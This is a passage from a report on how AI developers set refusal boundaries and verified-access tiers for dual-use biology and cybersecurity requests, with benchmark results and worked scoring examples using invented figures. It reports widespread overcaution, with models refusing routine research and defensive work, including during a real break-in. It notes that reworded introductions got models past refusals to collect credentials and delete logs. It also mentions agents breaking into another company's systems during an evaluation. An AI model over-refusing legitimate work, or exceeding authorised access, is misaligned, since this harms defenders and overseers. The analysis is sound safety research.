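Of the 19 models, Kimi K2.6 ranks first by refusal rate but thirteenth by J, while Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate and first by J. The rankings differ because refusing more benign prompts raises the overall refusal rate but lowers J. The overall rate rose by 16 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, but little of that increase reflected a gain in safety. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so nearly all of the increase came from refusing requests about human proteins.

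J has its own weakness because it treats every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct. In one of those prompts, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, a request that someone starting work on an antidote might also make. A company with a middle tier would want to answer that request for a verified laboratory.

The choice of target changes the ranking too. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that openly request harm, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of them. Replacing the dual-use prompts in the formula with these raises Gemini's J from 0.13 to 0.92, second only to Grok's. Gemini therefore separates harmful requests from harmless ones well if the target is open requests for harm, but poorly if it is any work on a controlled pathogen.

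Counting only refusals also hides partial answers. Gemini gave partial answers to 64% of the dual-use prompts, leaving out some of what the user had asked for. Those answers might be what a middle tier should give, or they might be usable procedures with a warning on top, and the label covers both.

The four Claude models in the study seemed to base refusals on the task as well as the subject. For human proteins, they refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. For borderline pathogens, they refused 35% of requests to write analysis code and every other kind of request. This is closer to restricting certain tasks than to banning a subject, but the models still refused a lot of ordinary enzyme design.

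### Routine research and surface wording

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested models on longer jobs, in which the model works as an agent with data files and software tools. They took 61 routine tasks from published research and invented 46 that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard. They ran each of 16 combinations of model and agent software three times on every task.

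The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model began reasoning. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. On the hazardous tasks, the systems missed many of the dangers, and nearly every combination refused routine work more often than hazardous work.

Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusal depends more on a request's wording than on its biology. The routine tasks are full of words like "pathogen", while the hazardous ones mostly avoid them. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91, which the team takes as a sign that the same trigger causes both kinds of refusal.

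The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a provider that is strict about all biology would produce it regardless of what triggered its filter. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is more convincing. A direct test would word the same task with and without the alarming terms, as Campbell and colleagues did with claims of authorisation in cybersecurity.

Some of the refusals may also have been reasonable. The team presents the routine tasks only as work that journals have already published, not as perfectly safe. A provider could restrict some of these tasks to verified users.

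When asked to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it, some models recognised hazards they had otherwise missed. Few runs got past the filters, so this result is preliminary. If it holds up, a filter that reads only the request is a poor way to assign tiers, and a slower check that examines the data would do better.

### What an added safeguard contributes

A company that builds a biology assistant on someone else's model may add its own safeguard to the provider's. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, set out to measure what the addition contributes. Let P be 1 if the provider refuses a request and 0 otherwise, and let D be 1 if the added safeguard warns, edits or refuses. Then

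intervention = P + (1 − P) × D

The added safeguard can only act on requests the provider lets through. If the provider already refuses 30% of harmless requests, nothing the company adds can bring the refusal rate for those requests below 30%.

Mahato describes each setting of a safeguard by four numbers: accuracy on ordinary biology tasks, the share of legitimate requests it interferes with, how much more often it acts on dual-use requests than on matched harmless ones, and accuracy on hazardous questions. Varying the threshold changes all four and produces a curve of utility against risk. A setting is on the frontier if no other setting is at least as good on every number and better on one.

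Mahato sent Claude Opus 4.5 a set of 104 pairs of biology questions, each with one question that a model should answer and one that it should refuse. Interference with the harmless questions was limited to 20%.

| Safeguard | Harmless questions affected | Questions to refuse affected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's refusals only | 29.8% | 88.5% | 58.7 points |
| With a Gemini model as moderator | 40.4% | 88.5% | 48.1 points |
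| With a filter based on wording | 29.8% | 91.3% | 61.5 points |

The provider's refusals account for almost all of the selectivity that both added safeguards appear to have in the final decisions. The Gemini moderator interfered with 11 more harmless questions and caught nothing extra, though some of those cases may be malformed replies, which the study counted against the moderator. The wording filter caught three more questions without interfering with any more harmless ones. All three rows exceed the 20% limit.

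An earlier experiment shows how the choice of harmless test requests can hide collateral damage. The wording filter and the provider together interfered with none of the ordinary research tasks in one test set, but with 45% of the harmless prompts from RefusalBench. A company that set its limit using the ordinary research tasks would have thought that harmless requests were unaffected.

Mahato also tried to use language models to check whether adding a warning to an answer or editing it had removed the dangerous content, which matters for any tier that gives limited answers. When asked to judge several criteria at once, the models detected the direction of a deliberate edit only 36% to 59% of the time, below the required 90%. Mahato therefore has no verified risk curve and does not claim a reduction in risk. Until a better checker exists, a middle tier based on verified users is easier to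 defend than one based on edited answers, because a company can at least tell whom it approved.

### When defence requires an attack

In cybersecurity, defenders often have to carry out the attack themselves. Suppose a scanner reports 200 possible flaws in a company's software. Many will be harmless in that company's set-up, and the surest way for defenders to find out which ones matter is to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and run it on a test machine. After the flaw is fixed, they run the exploit again to confirm that it fails. An attacker could use the same exploit against a company that hasn't fixed the flaw.

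OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how three levels of access treat dual-use cybersecurity requests. When a user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 either blocks the chat or declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether software is out of date. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. If the defender then asks to run the exploit against a live website, the model declines, but the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber complies.

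Both requests involve the same exploit, so the boundary between the two upper levels depends on which system is being attacked. A web address doesn't show whether the user has permission to attack that system, and GPT-5.5-Cyber's output in the published example includes no question about permission. The company therefore has to rely on its checks when approving the customer and on later monitoring for misuse.

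### OpenAI's tiers for security work

OpenAI began this programme as a pilot, which it announced in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) in February. It now runs under the name Daybreak, and OpenAI describes three levels:

| Level | Typical tasks | Users | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Secure code review, patching, planning for threats | Anyone | Ordinary safeguards |
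| Daybreak Blue | Sorting reported flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| Daybreak Red | Authorised attacks on systems, writing and testing exploits, controlled research on flaws | Approved organisations only | Fewer refusals on more models, plus specialised security models |

Some activities remain off limits even to verified defenders. In May, OpenAI said its safeguards would continue to block activities including stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. The rules for Daybreak also forbid testing any system without its owner's permission.

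The specialised models used to differ from the general ones mainly in which requests they refused. According to OpenAI, the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model that the company presents as a major advance in finding and fixing flaws. Organisations with Red access need further approval to use it. The top level therefore now restricts access to a more capable model, as well as to a more permissive one.

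Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a narrower group. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that only about 40 organisations were getting access. Limiting access this way avoids most of the work of labelling tasks, but it excludes nearly everyone who defends a network.

### Complaints, and the companies' reasons

The models in *Defensive Refusal Bias* refused about one in eight legitimate requests from defenders, so defenders have had reason to complain about a single refused category. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* calls the safeguards that Blue relaxes "annoying security controls". Verified access should reduce refusals of legitimate requests.

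Restricting access also creates a new complaint about who gets in. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that large companies can afford the required compliance, but the volunteers who maintain the open-source software those companies depend on cannot. Other people will eventually have similar models and use them to look for flaws in that software. O'Shei accepts that restricting a model that can write working exploits is practical, but thinks it only buys time.

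The companies limit access mainly because of the danger of the models themselves. According to Axios, Anthropic warned that Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting flaws to be released widely. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers because of similar fears about attacks. OpenAI says wider access depends on knowing who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. It expects access to broaden as those checks improve.

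O'Shei's objection applies more to Red than to Blue. Independent maintainers can apply for Blue but not for Red, so they can't use the models best suited to confirming that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI does offer selected maintainers of critical projects a security tool and usage credits, but small projects that nobody considers critical may need this help most.

### What finer tiers cost

Every extra tier adds a boundary where reviewers can disagree. If two reviewers disagree on 5% of requests at each boundary, going from two tiers to three roughly doubles their disagreements, from 5% to 10%. The mistakes also become less serious, because most move a request by only one tier. If a vaccine question lands in the middle tier by mistake, a verified laboratory still gets an answer, whereas with only two tiers it would get a refusal.

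The biology benchmarks classify some requests differently. BioSecBench-Refusal includes a routine task to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as a team developing an antivenom might. RefusalBench puts any protein with a toxin tag in its dual-use tier, so a model that refused this task would look overcautious on the first benchmark and well calibrated on the second. OpenAI's cybersecurity categories overlap, because one of its help pages lists malware analysis under both defensive operations and authorised offensive testing.

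Identity checks are another burden. To get Blue, an individual needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. These measures make it harder to steal or borrow an account, but they can't reveal what its real owner intends. Marshall and colleagues raise the same problem for biology, along with shared credentials and institutions whose oversight varies in quality. In July they wrote that nobody had systematically deployed such checks for AI in biology. Anthropic's looser rules for vetted users of Fable 5.1 may soon provide evidence on how well the checks work.

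Checks also take time. OpenAI reviews every application, and its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most companies to start with Blue and apply separately for Red. A company can't wait for a review during a break-in, so it needs approval beforehand. Approved users can still face delays with new models. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its ordinary safeguards for Blue users, who need Red access to get fewer refusals.

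The hardest problem is that someone could divide a dangerous project into twenty questions, each of which a student might ask, and get every answer from the open tier. BioTIER doesn't test for this, because each of its prompts is a single message. Narrowing the refused category probably makes dividing a project this way easier, because the model then answers more of the questions. If Barez and colleagues are right about dual-use knowledge, many of those answers are too useful to withhold.

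A company can respond by judging a user's requests together, as OpenAI's misuse monitoring presumably does to some extent. This fails when someone spreads the questions over several accounts or several companies' models. Verified access gives some protection, because the questions closest to the danger are in the middle tier, which requires an account the company can trace to a person or institution.

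## Comparing candidate boundaries: a worked example

Suppose a company wants to release a model that can't write working exploits. It wants the model to keep five other skills: vulnerability triage (deciding which reported flaws are real and urgent), patching, malware analysis, log analysis and general programming. The company is comparing three categories:

- All security content covers anything about attacking or defending computers.
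- Offensive content covers how attacks work, including malware and ways of moving through a network.
- Exploit writing alone covers turning a known flaw into code that gives an attacker something useful, such as control of a server.

The middle category resembles the one used by Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic designed the classifier to block reconnaissance and movement through a network as well as exploit development.

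The narrow category needs a rule for proofs of concept, which show that a flaw is real. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) divides each of 430 security tasks into three steps. For one flaw in the programming language PHP, the steps are explaining the faulty error handling, making PHP crash, and taking remote control of a server. Here, the narrow category includes only the last step.

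### Scoring the three categories

All the scores, skill levels, losses and limits for the company's categories are invented. Let T be the percentage of the target skill left after removal. Let L be the percentage lost from a kept skill, through refusals or wrong answers, and v the value of that skill. Then

score = w × T + (v₁L₁ + v₂L₂ + v₃L₃ + v₄L₄ + v₅L₅)

where w is the weight of harm. A lower score is better. The values add up to 1, so the sum in brackets is a weighted average loss. The weight w is the number of points of average loss that the company would accept to remove one more point of the target skill.

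| Invented figures | Value | All security content | Offensive content | Exploit writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target skill left | | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Loss on triage | 0.2 | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Loss on patching | 0.2 | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| Loss on malware analysis | 0.1 | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| Loss on log analysis | 0.1 | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Loss on general programming | 0.4 | 10% | 5% | 0% |
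| Weighted average loss | | 38 | 18 | 6 |

Removing even the narrow category damages triage and patching, because defenders use exploits to confirm flaws and check fixes (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). According to *FORGE* (2026), security teams usually rank flaws using descriptive data that nobody has checked against real exploitation attempts. Automated exploit writing could supply that check, but only if the model keeps the skill.

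The best category depends on the weight of harm:

| Weight of harm | All security content | Offensive content | Exploit writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 22 | **16** |
| 1 | 48 | **38** | 56 |
| 3 | **68** | 78 | 156 |

Exploit writing alone is the best boundary when w is below 0.4, offensive content when w is between 0.4 and 2, and all security content when w is above 2. These ranges are more useful than a single score because people who disagree about the exact weight may still agree that it lies between 0.4 and 2.

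The best boundary also depends on the values. A company that sells mainly to incident responders might raise the value of malware analysis from 0.1 to 0.5 and shrink the others in proportion. With w at 1, the scores become about 67, 61 and 58, and the best boundary is the one around exploit writing alone.

No experiment can supply these weights, but Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, suggest what to base them on. They judge harm by how much of an attack the model would carry out, how damaging the attack would be and how much expertise it would otherwise take. They judge value to defenders by how much a request could improve security and how often legitimate users make it. They think that frequency should come from data on real use, because experts tend to estimate it from their own careers.

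The weight given to harm should probably also reflect what attackers can get elsewhere. The three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused almost nothing and completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks, which is a reason to lower the weight. This reason is weaker for a company whose model is far better at writing exploits than any open one.

### How wrong labels change the ranking

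The scores so far assume perfect labels. Suppose the labels miss a share m of the material they should catch, and wrongly flag a share f of the harmless material outside the category. A simple estimate is

target skill left = T + m × (100 − T)

loss on a kept skill = L + f × (100 − L)

Deciding whether a page concerns security is easier than deciding whether it is offensive. Suppose the company labels the widest category, all security content, perfectly but misses 10% of the offensive content and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. With w at 1, the target skill left under the offensive category rises from 20% to 28%, and the average loss rises from 18 to about 22. The offensive category's score therefore rises from 38 to 50, and all security content now has the best (lowest) score, 48.

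If all three categories had those error rates, the scores would be about 60, 50 and 66, and the order would stay the same. The company therefore needs a separate error rate for each category, because the classifier's overall rate can't show which category the errors affect most.

An error rate of 10% is realistic for this kind of judgement. Saebo and colleagues had three security experts grade each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how close it brings someone to a working attack. They treated grades 1 and 2 as safe and 3 and 4 as risky. Pairs of experts disagreed about whether a proof of concept was safe or risky 17.6% of the time. If the experts made independent mistakes at the same rate, each was wrong about 10% of the time, because the chance that exactly one of two experts is wrong would then be 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%.

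The estimate treats every mistake as equally harmful. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the first few errors weakened a filter most, so small error rates probably matter more than these formulas imply. False alarms can also affect skills far from the target. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, a new classifier blocked one known jailbreak over 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

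### A minimum level for each kept skill

With perfect labels and w at 1, the offensive category has the lowest score even though removing it also removes 70% of the model's malware analysis, because that loss adds only 7 points. If all malware analysis were lost, the score would be 41, still the lowest.

Real benchmarks have the same problem. Saebo and colleagues score models with a formula equivalent to Youden's J. A model that explains flaws but refuses every proof of concept would score 0.733, despite refusing all 157 safe ones. GPT-6 Astra came closest to that score, with 0.724, by behaving almost exactly this way.

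Losing one skill can matter a great deal in an emergency. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to respond, leading models refused to help with critical defensive work, so the company switched to open-weight models.

The company can prevent this by setting a minimum for each kept skill before it computes any scores. Suppose every kept skill must retain at least 60% of its original level. Removing all security content fails on triage, malware analysis and log analysis. Removing offensive content fails on malware analysis, which retains only 30%. Removing only exploit writing passes, and the other two options stay ruled out whatever weights the company chooses.

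A minimum is somewhat arbitrary, since a skill at 61% is hardly more useful than one at 59%. It also puts keeping a skill ahead of preventing the harm, no matter how large the harm is. A company that feared a catastrophic attack might reasonably sacrifice malware analysis. It should lower the minimum for that skill openly and explain why, so that defenders know what they are losing.

Test scores also vary by chance, so a model that solves 65 of 100 test problems could easily have a true success rate below 60%. Mahato allowed for this in biology by checking a cautious upper estimate of interference, instead of the measured rate, against the 20% limit. The procedure could also return "infeasible" when no setting met the limit.

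Our company may reach the same result. If it also requires that at most 35% of the target skill remain, removing only exploit writing fails too, because it leaves 50%. The company then has to revise the boundary.

### When to split a category

The company should split a category when one part of it causes most of the damage to a kept skill but contributes little to removing the target. Here the obvious candidate is malware analysis. Suppose the company takes it out of the offensive category and tests again:

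| Invented figures | Offensive content | Offensive content without malware analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Target skill left | 20% | 28% |
| Loss on triage | 30% | 25% |
| Loss on patching | 10% | 10% |
| Loss on malware analysis | 70% | 25% |
| Loss on log analysis | 10% | 5% |
| Loss on general programming | 5% | 5% |
| Score with w at 1 | 38 | 40 |

The new category scores slightly worse but meets every limit, so the company should choose it. It needs more careful labels, though, because labellers must now distinguish analysing malware from writing it. If the labels miss 10% of the material, the remaining target skill rises to 35.2%, just over the limit.

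Some evidence suggests that closely related security skills can be separated. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5 found flaws almost as well as the more capable Mythos 5 but was much worse at turning them into exploits. Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. This gives some support to using a narrow category, though comparing two models is weaker evidence than training the same model with and without those tasks.

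### When to widen it

Widening the boundary makes sense when the target skill survives because the category left out something the skill depends on, such as strong proofs of concept. Saebo and colleagues gave two models working proofs of concept and asked them to build exploits. With proofs graded 4, one model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks. If a category covered finished exploits but not these proofs, an attacker would therefore have very little left to do. The company could move proofs graded 3 or 4 inside the boundary and leave simple crashes outside.

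A pass-or-fail test may not show that the boundary needs widening. *ExploitBench* (2026) instead grades how far a model gets towards taking over a browser's JavaScript engine. Most public models stalled partway, while an unreleased one could run code of its choice by exploiting 18 of 41 flaws. If a model no longer finishes exploits after the removal but still gets most of the way, too much of the target skill is left.

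Each addition should remove enough of the target skill to justify its cost:

minimum weight of harm = increase in average loss ÷ decrease in target skill left

Widening the category from exploit writing alone to offensive content adds 12 points of average loss and removes 30 more points of the target, so it is worthwhile if w is above 0.4. The wide Wikipedia filter did much worse, raising the penalty on adjacent subjects by 60 points and the penalty on biology by one. On those two figures alone, it would be worthwhile only if w were above 60.

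### When to change the labelling unit

Changing the width won't help if the labelled pieces are too large. If labellers agree about the paragraphs of an incident report but not about the whole report, the company should label paragraphs or tokens.

Training on poor labels may also work better with smaller units. Rathi and Radford trained a strong classifier on labels from a weak one. The strong classifier outperformed the weak one when both classified tokens, but did worse when both classified documents.

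For requests, it may be better to label whole conversations. Linder and colleagues warn that labels on single requests can miss an attack split into small steps.

If the labels stay poor, the company can change the removal method instead. Shilov and colleagues varied the rates of both missed and false labels in their bilingual experiment. At most settings where the labels missed some Spanish text, gradient masking removed more of the model's Spanish ability than filtering did. The advantage was clearest when the labels caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish text. Masking generally harmed the model's English more than filtering did, especially when the labels were good.

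### When no boundary is acceptable

Even after the company splits the category and improves the labels, every candidate boundary may still break a limit. This is likely when a skill the company wants to keep includes the skill it wants to remove. For example, if triage requires confirming flaws by exploiting them, no boundary can remove exploit writing and keep all of triage.

The company could then offer two versions of the model, perhaps from a single training run with gradient masking. Alternatively, Rathi and Radford suggest filtering the public version's training data, then training a copy of that model on the removed material for trusted users. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker.

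Our company could also keep one model and restrict access to some of its skills. Anthropic lets anyone use its general models to triage security alerts and patch known flaws, but its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation. It also offers verified tiers, including Defense Access, which covers analyzing malware and validating flaws, and Red Team Access, which covers exploit development. With a similar arrangement, our company could keep a strict public boundary without taking malware analysis away from every defender.

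### What an outside reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer who sees only the final score can't tell whether the company chose the weights to favour the boundary it already wanted. The reviewer should ask for the weights and limits, when the company set them, and these four things:

1. The definition that the labellers used, with its date and any later changes. Anthropic publishes detailed examples for its four classifier categories but says that the classifiers may change in response to feedback. Test results are useful only if the reviewer knows which version they describe.
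2. Borderline examples, with labels and reasons. Some should be pairs that look alike but may deserve different answers. Linder and colleagues compare making a program start automatically on a Windows computer with doing the same on a Cisco network device, which they judge riskier and less common in legitimate work. Other pairs should ask for the same action in different words. Three leading models refused a request to collect stored credentials and delete the logs, then complied when it had a different introduction.
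3. Labeller agreement near the boundary, as well as overall. In *CyberDualEval*, pairs of experts chose exactly the same grade 52.5% of the time but agreed on safe or risky 82.4% of the time. The second figure matters more for a single boundary, and the first for a company that wants several tiers.
4. Results for each adjacent skill before and after removal, with the number of tests and separate counts of refusals and wrong answers. The reviewer should also check what the model produced before it refused. Saebo and colleagues found 12 cases in which a model or its provider's filter had stopped the work but a working proof of concept or exploit was already among the saved files.
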